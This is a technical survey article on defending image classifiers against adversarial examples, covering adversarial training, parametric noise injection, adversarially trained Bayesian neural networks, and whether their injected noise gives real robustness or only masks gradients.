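# Learned noise and Bayesian weights in adversarially trained networks

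## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and networks that use randomness

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. An attacker can usually make it misclassify a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the designers attack the network while training it and correct its answers on the attacked pictures. From 2017, some groups tried adding random noise inside the network instead. In 2018, two groups combined the two defences and let training determine the strength of the randomness. Both reported more robustness than adversarial training alone had given. But the usual attacks use gradients to choose the pixel changes, and noise disturbs gradients, so a noisy network can score well in a test without being any harder to fool.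 The main difficulty in judging such networks is telling whether they are more robust or only disrupt the attacks used to test them.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered picture that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier labels incorrectly. The most important measure here is the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation bound ε is the maximum ℓ∞ distance allowed. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range.

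Most published figures are for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures (10,000 of them for testing), each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has perturbed them within the bound. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value, because a better attack may find adversarial examples that a worse one missed.

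In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the full details of the defence. For networks that use random numbers, Athalye and colleagues specify that the attacker knows the distribution of those numbers but not the values that will be drawn at test time. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and either queries the network many times or builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and hopes they also fool the target.

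White-box attacks mostly use the gradient of the loss. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on picture $x$ with true label $y$, and its gradient with respect to $x$ gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that makes the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

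Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t + a \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the step size, often 2/255, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the edge of the allowed range. The attack usually starts from a random point inside that range. PGD can reduce accuracy much more than FGSM. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) attacked an ordinary ResNet-20, a small convolutional network with 92.1% clean accuracy, using ε = 8/255. FGSM cut its accuracy to 14.1%, and seven steps of PGD cut it to zero.

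### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the network's loss on a given picture. The designer then chooses weights that minimize this worst-case loss averaged over the data, which is the outer minimization. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights on the pictures that PGD returns.

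This works only if PGD comes near the true inner maximum, which isn't guaranteed because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random places around each of several pictures, and the runs ended at different peaks of nearly the same height. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. At larger bounds, training on FGSM examples, which take less computation to produce, gave no robustness to PGD because the networks fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces. Network size also mattered, as some small networks trained against PGD assigned every picture to one class.

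Their wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, trained with seven PGD steps at 8/255, reached 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. When they computed the seven-step examples on an independently trained copy instead, accuracy was 64.2%, so access to the network's own gradients lowered accuracy by about 14 points. A defence that spoils those gradients can therefore considerably raise its measured robust accuracy, even if it removes no adversarial examples.

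### What deterministic networks reach today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and one method that needs no gradients. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the 98 robust models listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% and a best of 75.28%. On average, these models' clean accuracy is 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

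The record was reached in two steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a very large WideResNet on 300 million synthetic pictures and reached 73.71% robust accuracy. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, kept its weights and inserted an operator before each activation function that replaces values close to their channel's average with the average itself. This raised robust accuracy to 75.28% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 93.63%. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the operator blocks gradients, which is a reason for caution. They therefore tested a small ResNet-18 with an attack that uses no gradients and a PGD variant designed around the operator, and an improvement of about two to three points survived both. The safer figure for adversarial training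 alone is still 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues expect further scaling to level off near 90%, partly because some perturbed pictures no longer look like their original class to people either.

Neither figure makes a fair comparison for most random networks, whose designers used much smaller architectures and no synthetic data. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 is a closer match. Amini and colleagues measured 47.77% for a standard one under a strong version of PGD, before adding their operator. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for the same architecture with a fast form of adversarial training; a multi-step method did better but took several times as much computation. If a random network of that size had a robust accuracy well above the low fifties at 8/255, the result would be remarkable, and the attack would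 be the first thing to examine.

### Putting noise into the network

All the networks described so far are deterministic, so the same picture always produces the same output. A stochastic layer's output also depends on new random numbers at each forward pass, for instance because the layer adds Gaussian noise to its input or samples its weights. A draw is one sample of all the random numbers in the network. Each draw fixes one classifier, so a network with stochastic layers is a family of classifiers that share their trained parameters. Such networks commonly average the outputs of several draws to predict a class.

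Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, introduced the design that the later ones build on. They placed a noise layer before every convolution. Each layer adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They set σ by hand to 0.2 before the first convolution, where pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and to 0.1 before the others. Training uses clean pictures and the ordinary loss, with new noise at each update. At test time the network processes the picture $n$ times, sums the class probabilities, and picks the class with the largest total. Liu and colleagues used 50 passes in their main experiments, though accuracy had stopped rising at about 10.

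Noise has to be present in training for this to work. Adding it only at test time, to a network trained without it, reduced accuracy on clean pictures to about 20%. Jensen's inequality also supports using this training loss for the averaged classifier. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the loss of the averaged probabilities can never exceed the average of the individual losses. Training lowers that average, which is an upper bound on the averaged classifier's loss.

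Why should any of this help against an attacker? Liu and colleagues offered two reasons, and both recur throughout the later literature.

One is regularisation, meaning that noise in training steers the weights towards smoother functions. Write $\ell_0$ for the loss without noise and $z$ for the noise. For small σ, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(z)\big] \approx \ell_0 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_z^2\, \ell_0\big)$$

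The first-order term disappears because the noise averages to zero. This leaves the ordinary loss plus a penalty on curvature, which grows with the square of the noise strength. Liu and colleagues interpret the penalty as a limit on the Lipschitz constant, the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the input. This interpretation is not rigorous, because it treats the loss as convex and the loss of a deep network is not. Still, the general idea of using noise as a regulariser is old and fairly uncontroversial, and Rakin and colleagues also start from the use of Gaussian noise for this purpose in ordinary training.

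The other reason is that noise at test time serves to "perturb the gradient to fool gradient-based attacks", as Liu and colleagues put it. Each time the attacker computes a gradient, the network uses a different draw of the noise, and the attack direction that harms the network under one draw may have little effect under the next.

Their results looked strong against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation without a fixed bound on its size. A constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to misclassification, and a larger $c$ makes the attack stronger. They adapted the attack to account for the network's randomness. On CIFAR-10 with $c = 0.03$, random self-ensemble kept 86.06% accuracy, compared with 47.93% for the best earlier defence in their main comparison and 8.93% for the same kind of network without a defence. At $c = 0.2$, random self-ensemble's accuracy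 fell to 34.75%. PGD-based adversarial training still did slightly better, but took roughly ten times as long to train.

Random self-ensemble did less well under PGD. Rakin and colleagues list its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 40%, compared with 46.1% for an adversarially trained network with nearly the same clean accuracy. The two figures come from different architectures, so the size of the gap means little, but they make it hard to argue that hand-set noise can replace adversarial training.

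### Why a disturbed gradient is weak protection

The first reason for noise concerns the classifier that training produces, and the second concerns the attacker's tools. Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises because gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples that still exist. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. They defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on it.

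Randomness masks gradients because a single-draw attack, which computes each step from one random draw, poorly estimates the direction that would increase the network's average loss. An averaged-gradient attack, known as expectation over transformation (EOT), improves the estimate by averaging the gradients from many draws before each step. Two of the defences that Athalye and colleagues reduced to 0% accuracy used randomness, one by dropping activations at random and the other by transforming its input at random.

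So an attacker with enough computing time can recover much of what the noise hides. Experiments that remove the randomness also cast doubt on the second reason. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) describes deterministic versions of three published random defences, which held up about as well under white-box PGD as the originals. None of the three was a network with trained noise, so the finding carries over only by analogy. There is some evidence the other way for random self-ensemble. When Liu and colleagues kept the noise in training but switched it off for testing, accuracy under weaker attacks dropped. The test-time noise evidently helped, but their experiment doesn't show whether it did so by averaging many classifiers or by disturbing the attack.

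Random self-ensemble could also be improved in two obvious ways, since its noise strength was guessed and then refined in a few trials, and its training included no adversarial examples. Rakin and colleagues made the noise strength a trainable parameter, and in *ADV-BNN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) replaced each fixed weight with a trainable probability distribution. Both groups trained against PGD from the start.

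## Training the strength of injected noise

Rakin and colleagues' parametric noise injection (PNI) replaces the hand-set noise of random self-ensemble with one trainable noise coefficient α for each layer. This adds only 20 parameters to the roughly 270,000 in a ResNet-20.

### The noise and its coefficient

Let $v$ be any array of numbers in a layer: its weights, its input or its output. PNI replaces each element $v_i$ with

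$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the elements of $v$ itself. An α of 0.25 therefore means noise a quarter as large as the spread of the values it disturbs. Because σ follows $v$, a layer can't drown out the noise by making all its weights larger, as it could if the noise had a fixed size. The sign of α makes no difference, since Gaussian noise is symmetric.

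By default the noise goes on the weights. At every forward pass, the layer code in *noise_layer.py* computes σ from the current weights, draws a noise array of the same shape and runs the layer with the sum of the two. All the pictures in a batch share that draw. The code treats σ as a constant when it computes gradients. (Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the code here, because the formula for σ in the first version of the paper lacks the square inside the root.)

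The gradient for α is simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_i}\,\eta_i$$

Backpropagation supplies the first factor anyway, and the second is the noise that the layer has just drawn. If the sum is positive, this particular noise pushed the weights mostly in directions that increase the loss, and the update lowers α. A single draw gives only a rough estimate, but training makes many thousands of updates. Their average direction follows from differentiating the Taylor expansion for small noise:

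$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\right] \approx \alpha\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_v^2 L\big)$$

So gradient descent shrinks α where the loss curves upwards around the current weights, and increases it where the loss curves downwards. Training moves the weights towards a minimum, where the loss curves upwards, so training should remove the noise unless something else counteracts this.

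### The training procedure

Rakin and colleagues start every α at 0.25 and update it by gradient descent with momentum, like the weights. They exempt it from weight decay, the routine shrinking of parameters at each update, because that would pull α towards zero. The loss gives equal weight to a clean picture $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\tilde\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\tilde\theta, x', y)$$

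Here $\tilde\theta$ stands for the weights with noise added. One training update runs as follows:

1. Pass the clean picture through the network and record the class it predicts.
2. Run seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 to increase the loss for that class, with the noise switched on and a new draw at every step.
3. Pass the clean and the perturbed picture through the noisy network and average their losses, this time using the true label.
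4. Update the weights and every α.

The attack uses the predicted class instead of the true label to prevent label leaking, in which the perturbation carries traces of the true label that the network can learn to exploit. *CVPR 2019 PNI* (He, Rakin and Fan, 2019) documents the published code, in which adversarial training starts by default only after five epochs (passes through the training set). The network normalises its input in a fixed first layer, so the attack changes raw pixel values and ε keeps its usual meaning.

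He and colleagues argue that the optimiser will settle on a moderate α, because too much noise lowers accuracy and too little provides no regularisation. The first reason is sound, since strong noise raises both terms of the loss. The second is weaker, because the loss does not reward regularisation. Each update moves α only in the direction that lowers the current training loss, so noise can survive only if it lowers the loss on some of the training pictures. These are probably the perturbed pictures. PGD has tuned them to be as harmful as possible to the network it attacked, so a random change to the weights may well make them less harmful.

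### Two ways for the training to fail

Rakin and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in three ways and listed the final α of every layer. The values below are for the first five convolutions, followed by the range over the other fifteen layers.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, examples made without noise | Adversarial training, examples made with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, convolution 1 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.146 |
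| α, convolution 2 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.081 |
| α, convolution 3 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.049 |
| α, convolution 4 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.097 |
| α, convolution 5 | 0.004 | 5.856 | 0.771 |
| α, other layers | 0.001–0.009 | 0.000–0.006 | 0.001–0.033 |
| Clean accuracy | 92.11% | 71.00% | 84.89% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 14.08% | 26.34% | 54.48% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.00% | 18.11% | 45.94% |

Under ordinary training, every coefficient fell from 0.25 to below 0.01, as the curvature argument predicts. With noise this weak, the network scored the same as a ResNet-20 without any defence.

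In the middle column, Rakin and colleagues left the noise out while PGD made the adversarial examples and put it back for the weight update. Nineteen coefficients collapsed and one grew to 5.856, making the noise almost six times as large as the spread of that layer's weights. They suspect exploding gradients, but the training setup may also have driven the growth. PGD had tuned each example to the noise-free weights, so a large α would lower the adversarial loss by moving the weights away from those values. The network still classified 71% of clean pictures correctly, probably because the shortcut connections of a ResNet carry the signal around the noisy layer.

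Even the successful run removed most of the noise. Nineteen of the twenty coefficients ended below their starting value, and only the first five convolutions ended with an α above 0.04. The fifth convolution, where the failed run had exploded, had by far the most noise relative to its weights.

The decline may also continue for as long as training does. In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) tracked the average noise coefficient of a PNI-trained ResNet and found that it approached zero during training. The noise strength that PNI learns therefore depends partly on when training stops, and they concluded that PNI depends on choosing the right number of epochs. Their own method adds a reward for noise to the loss. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, also trained the scale of activation noise in the same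 way as PNI. They found that it usually became too small and the network lost much of its robustness.

### Where to put the noise, and how many coefficients to train

Under seven-step PGD at 8/255, the successful run reached 45.94% accuracy, 6.8 points above the deterministic baseline's 39.14%. Accuracy under FGSM rose by about eight points, from 46.55%, and clean accuracy by one, from 83.84%. Rakin and colleagues emphasise the gain in clean accuracy because defences that improve robustness often reduce it.

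The authors obtained these results with noise on the weights. Noise on the outputs of the layers gave 43.83% under PGD, noise on their inputs 43.63%, and noise on the input image alone 43.25%. Noise on the image alone thus produced about 60% of the gain. Combining weight noise with activation noise gave at most 43.80%, less than weight noise alone. The authors compare the advantage of weight noise to that of DropConnect over dropout. DropConnect randomly removes single connections during training, while dropout removes whole units. They acknowledge that the mechanism is hard to identify.

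The ranking may not hold in general. Dziedzic and Krishnan set the noise by hand and trained without adversarial examples, and they found that activation noise gave much more robustness than weight noise. They note that a network has roughly ten times as many activation values as weights, and that activations vary about ten times as much, so they tolerate more noise. PNI scales its noise by σ, which accounts for the difference in variation and may explain part of the disagreement. But Dziedzic and Krishnan's hand-tuned activation noise, combined with adversarial training, still beat PNI in most of their tests, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Training the noise strength therefore saves some tuning but doesn't reliably find the best strength.

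The designer can also choose how many weights share a coefficient. He and colleagues list three versions for ResNet-20:

| One coefficient for each | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 84.89% | 54.48% | 45.94% |
| Output channel | 85.17% | 56.51% | 48.40% |
| Single weight | 80.69% | 55.13% | 49.07% |

Using a separate coefficient for each weight gives the highest score under PGD, but it nearly doubles the number of parameters and lowers clean accuracy by about four points. He and colleagues prefer one coefficient per channel. The same group used that version again in *Robust Sparse Regularization* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2019), a paper on pruned networks, and measured 46.11% under PGD for ResNet-20, against 39.44% for the baseline. The two reported results for the same design differ by 2.3 points, almost as much as the supposed advantage of one coefficient per channel over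 one per layer. In all three versions the noise on each weight is independent of the rest, whereas Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* that correlated activation noise generally protected a small network better against strong white-box attacks.

### Switching the noise off

If the noise works as a regulariser, the trained weights should be more robust even without it. The noise-off test sets the noise to zero after training and repeats the attack. For ResNet-20 with weight noise, accuracy under PGD dropped from 45.94% to 31.45%, which is 7.7 points below the baseline trained without noise. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 85.48%.

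With the noise off, the other placements all scored below the baseline of 39.14%, between 33.2% and 34.9%. Weight noise had the highest score with the noise on and the lowest with it off, and the reverse was true of noise on the image alone. For ResNet-20, the benefit depends on having noise at test time.

Larger networks lose less accuracy. Rakin and colleagues repeated the test on deeper versions of ResNet-20 and on versions with 1.5, 2 and 4 times as many channels. The table gives robust accuracy under seven-step PGD. The ResNet-20 figures differ slightly from those above because the paper lists this network twice.

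| Network | Parameters | Baseline | PNI, noise on | PNI, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 0.66 million | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20, 1.5× wide | 0.61 million | 42.0% | 46.7% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-20, 2× wide | 1.07 million | 43.1% | 46.1% | 39.1% |
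| ResNet-20, 4× wide | 4.29 million | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

Switching off the noise lowers accuracy under attack by 14.3 points on ResNet-20, but by only 4.7 on ResNet-56 and 5.3 on the widest network. Of these networks, only ResNet-56 beats its baseline without noise, by 41.6% to 40.1%. This is the paper's best evidence that training with noise improves the weights themselves, but it is weak. The baselines stop improving after ResNet-32, so the 41.6% is still lower than the 42.1% that a plain, adversarially trained ResNet-32 achieves with about half the parameters. Results also vary a lot between networks of similar depth. With the noise on, PNI gains 1.4 points on ResNet-32 and 7.7 on ResNet-44, so ResNet-56's 1.5-point lead without noise is small by comparison. The noise-off results are somewhat better under FGSM, a weaker attack, with 49.9% against a baseline of 48.2% for ResNet-44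 and 51.1% against 48.8% for ResNet-56.

The gain from PNI also depends on the network's width. Quadrupling the width of ResNet-20 cuts the gain from 6.8 points to 3.0, but there is no such trend with depth.

The paper on pruned networks includes a second noise-off test. The authors trained a VGG-16, an older and much larger architecture, with per-channel noise and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, then deleted half of the weights. The network scored 47.70% with the noise on and 41.61% with it off, against a baseline of 37.57%. The weight penalty alone can account for the roughly four-point gain that remained with the noise off, because a network trained with the penalty and no noise scored 42.01% after the same pruning. The authors also write that noise at test time contributes heavily to the robustness.

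The test shows very little on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because adding weight noise hardly improved on adversarial training alone. Rakin and colleagues measured 94.99% with the noise on and 93.81% with it off, compared with 94.75% for adversarial training alone.

### What the noise-off test can show

With the noise off, PGD has exact gradients and the ResNet-20's accuracy falls. This would happen if the noise had only spoiled the attacker's gradients (gradient masking), but it could also happen if the noisy network really were harder to fool, because the noise-free network is not the average of the noisy ones. The Taylor expansion of the loss for small noise also applies to the probability that the network assigns to the true class, so the gap between the average and the noise-free network grows with the square of α. At an α of 0.771, this gap can be large, and the expansion is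 no longer a close approximation.

Suppose a network misclassifies a perturbed picture with the noise off, but classifies it correctly with 80 out of 100 random draws of noisy weights. With the noise on, it is right 80% of the time if it answers from a single pass, as PNI does, and almost always if it takes a majority vote over many passes. To do better, the attacker would need one perturbation that fools most of the draws, and there may be none within the bound. This robustness is real, but the network loses it when the noise is turned off.

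The test also runs the network under conditions that were absent from training. ResNets rescale their convolution outputs using averages collected during training, and under PNI those averages come from noisy weights. The small rise in clean accuracy suggests that this mismatch does no harm on ordinary pictures, but attacked pictures lie closer to class boundaries and may be more sensitive to it.

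A low score with the noise off therefore rules out only the explanation that training with noise made the weights more robust on their own. It doesn't show whether the noise spoils the attacker's gradients or makes the classifier truly harder to fool. If a network beats its baseline with the noise off, random gradients can't be the reason, since there are none. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Rakin and colleagues trained with PNI alone, only ResNet-56 beats its baseline under PGD with the noise off.

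### The authors' case against misleading gradients

Because of their noise-off results, Rakin and colleagues asked whether the gain came from randomness weakening the attack. They concluded that it did not and gave several arguments.

A defence that mainly regularises should improve accuracy under attack without lowering it on clean pictures, and PNI does this in nearly all the reported comparisons. But this result doesn't rule out gradient masking, because noise can be mild enough to leave clean predictions intact and still disturb the small gradient differences that an attack relies on.

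Another argument uses transferred examples. The authors trained one ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training and another with PNI, then attacked each with examples made on the other. Accuracy was 75.13% for the PNI network and 75.23% for the plain one, so they concluded that noise has a negligible effect on the strength of PGD. Jeddi and colleagues found a larger difference with the smaller ResNet-20. Examples made on the plain network reduced the PNI network's accuracy to 58.27%, while examples made on the PNI network reduced the plain network's accuracy to 63.04%. This is consistent with noise making the examples weaker, though the two figures also reflect how robust each target is.

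Rakin and colleagues also tried a black-box attack, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates gradients by comparing the network's outputs for slightly different inputs. On 200 test pictures it succeeded almost 80% of the time against the plain ResNet-18 and 57.72% of the time against PNI with weight noise. Because the network draws new noise for every query, part of each difference between outputs is random, which also makes the estimated gradient less accurate. The lower success rate is therefore not clear evidence of robustness that doesn't depend on gradients. Dziedzic and Krishnan had a related problem with an attack that follows the boundary between classes. The boundary moves at every query, so a picture that is adversarial at one query may not be at the next, and only about 20% of their starting points remained usable.

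PNI had mixed results against the Carlini–Wagner attack, measured by the average Euclidean (ℓ2) distance the attack had to move a picture to fool the network. For ResNet-18, PNI raised this distance from 2.39 to 2.62. For the widest ResNet-20, it stayed about the same, at 1.95 compared with 1.97, although PNI had gained three points on that network under PGD.

PNI showed none of the five warning signs of gradient masking listed in the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) later retested it with averaged gradients in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, and concluded that passing the checklist doesn't prove that a defense is free of gradient masking.

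Rakin and colleagues gave most weight to an argument based on a longer attack. They reasoned that if PNI survived only because each gradient came from a single random draw, more steps should eventually break it. They increased PGD from 7 steps to as many as 100 on ResNet-18. Accuracy fell at first, both for PNI and for plain adversarial training, and levelled off at about 40 steps, with PNI still ahead at 100. They concluded that even if PNI does obscure gradients to some extent, this is not the main source of its robustness. The experiment does show that 7 steps were too few for a full-strength attack. But each step still used a gradient from a single draw, so adding steps did not make the individual gradients more accurate.

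## Adversarially training a distribution over weights

The noise in parametric noise injection tends to disappear during training because no term in the loss directly rewards it. Adv-BNN, introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2018, trains a distribution over the weights and adds a term from Bayesian statistics that directly rewards noise.

### Prior, posterior and variational inference

Bayesian inference starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. For neural networks it is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the true labels of the training set $D$. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, which favours weights that are plausible and also fit the data:

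$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

To classify a picture, a Bayesian neural network draws several sets of weights from the posterior and averages their class probabilities.

The denominator $p(D)$, called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over every possible setting of the weights. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network with millions of weights. Variational inference avoids it by choosing a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and searching for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w) - \log p(w)]$, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The search relies on an identity:

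$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big)$$

The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the evidence lower bound reduces the distance between $q$ and the posterior by the same amount, and the bound can be computed without $p(D)$. In practice, this means training on the usual loss, averaged over random weights, plus the KL divergence from the prior, as the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains. The usual way to estimate that average is to sample weights, which *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) still calls the gold standard for training such networks.

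### The weights and the loss

Adv-BNN gives each weight its own Gaussian, with a trainable mean $\mu_i$ and a trainable standard deviation $\sigma_i = \exp(s_i)$. The exponential keeps the standard deviation positive. At every forward pass, the network draws

$$w_i = \mu_i + \exp(s_i)\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The random number $\eta_i$ does not depend on the trained parameters $\mu_i$ and $s_i$, so backpropagation can compute gradients for both. The gradient for $\mu_i$ is the ordinary gradient for the weight, and the gradient for $s_i$ is that gradient times $\exp(s_i)\,\eta_i$. Parametric noise injection updates its coefficient α in nearly the same way.

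The prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s_0$ for every weight. The KL term then has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i \left[\log\frac{s_0}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{2 s_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

The part with $\mu_i^2$ acts like weight decay. The logarithm grows without limit as $\sigma_i$ approaches zero, so training can't remove the noise entirely.

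Liu and colleagues put the attacker inside the likelihood. For $N$ training pictures, the objective is

$$\min_{\mu, s}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta_j\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[-\log p(y_j \mid x_j + \delta_j, w)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The KL weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Standard variational inference uses λ = 1, but Liu and colleagues found that this can regularise too strongly when the dataset is small or the model large.

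How much noise survives follows from the same small-noise expansion as before. Suppose the average loss has positive curvature $h_i$ in the direction of weight $i$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_i$ to zero gives

$$\sigma_i^2 \approx \frac{1}{\,N h_i/\lambda + 1/s_0^2\,}$$

A weight that hardly affects the loss keeps noise close to the prior width, and the noise shrinks as the weight's effect on the loss grows. Lowering λ reduces the noise in every weight. With the CIFAR-10 settings ($N$ = 50,000, λ = 1, $s_0$ = 0.05), a weight with curvature 0.01 would settle at a standard deviation of about 0.033. With the settings for STL-10, a set of larger photographs ($N$ = 5,000, λ = 1/50, $s_0$ = 0.15), it would settle at about 0.020, although the prior is three times as wide. This may be why Liu and colleagues found the prior width "not sensitive".

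### The training loop and its practical choices

One training update runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of pictures and run ten steps of PGD against it, drawing new weights at every step. The bound is 8/256 for CIFAR-10 and STL-10.
2. Draw another set of weights and classify the perturbed pictures with it.
3. Compute the classification loss and add λ/N times the KL term.
4. Backpropagate and update every $\mu_i$ and $s_i$.

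Clean pictures don't enter the loss, whereas parametric noise injection gives them half the weight.

Storing a mean and a standard deviation for each weight doubles the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues report that total training time increases little over ordinary adversarial training. Prediction takes more computation, because the network has to average several forward passes. On ImageNet-143, a 143-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, 10 to 20 passes were enough, and this number didn't depend on the strength of the attack. Liu and colleagues also say they didn't tune the settings very hard.

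The most restrictive choice is the fully factorised Gaussian, which draws every weight independently. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights precisely but barely constrain either one alone. In the true posterior, the two weights would vary widely in opposite directions. A factorised distribution can't represent this, so it must either make both weights nearly fixed or allow sums that fit the data badly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and consider it especially serious for convolutional networks, where the values within one kernel seem to be highly correlated. They kept the factorised form because it is simple and fast.

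### What is still Bayesian about the result

The identity behind variational inference holds for a fixed set of training data. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) object in *Attacking Bayes* that Adv-BNN replaces those data with adversarial examples generated during training, so the trained distribution no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. Liu and colleagues correctly describe their objective as an even looser lower bound on the evidence, since the worst perturbation can only reduce the expected log-likelihood. If the gap between the bound and the evidence were exactly the KL divergence between $q$ and the posterior, raising the bound would always bring $q$ closer to the posterior. Here the gap also includes the reduction in expected log-likelihood caused by the attack, so raising the bound may not bring $q$ closer.

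Under the objective above, $q$ also can't approximate the posterior of a different model that accounts for the attacker. The maximum over perturbations is outside the average over weights, so the worst perturbation depends on the whole distribution. A single setting of the weights therefore has no likelihood of its own to use in Bayes' theorem.

Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, reverse the order. For each setting of the weights, they take the lowest probability that the network gives the true class anywhere within the bound, and mix it with the probability for the clean picture. This "robust likelihood" depends only on the weights and the data. Multiplying it by the prior and normalising gives a proper distribution over weights, which standard inference methods can approximate. Wicker and colleagues call the robust likelihood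 a well-defined probability. That is doubtful, because the worst input differs from class to class, so the values for all the classes can add up to less than one. Feng and colleagues don't accept this method as Bayesian inference either, because it too changes the objective and so misses the best approximation to the original posterior.

The order also determines which attacker the network trains against. In Adv-BNN, the attacker must choose one perturbation before the weights are drawn, whereas in the robust likelihood it sees the drawn weights first, so its attack is at least as strong.

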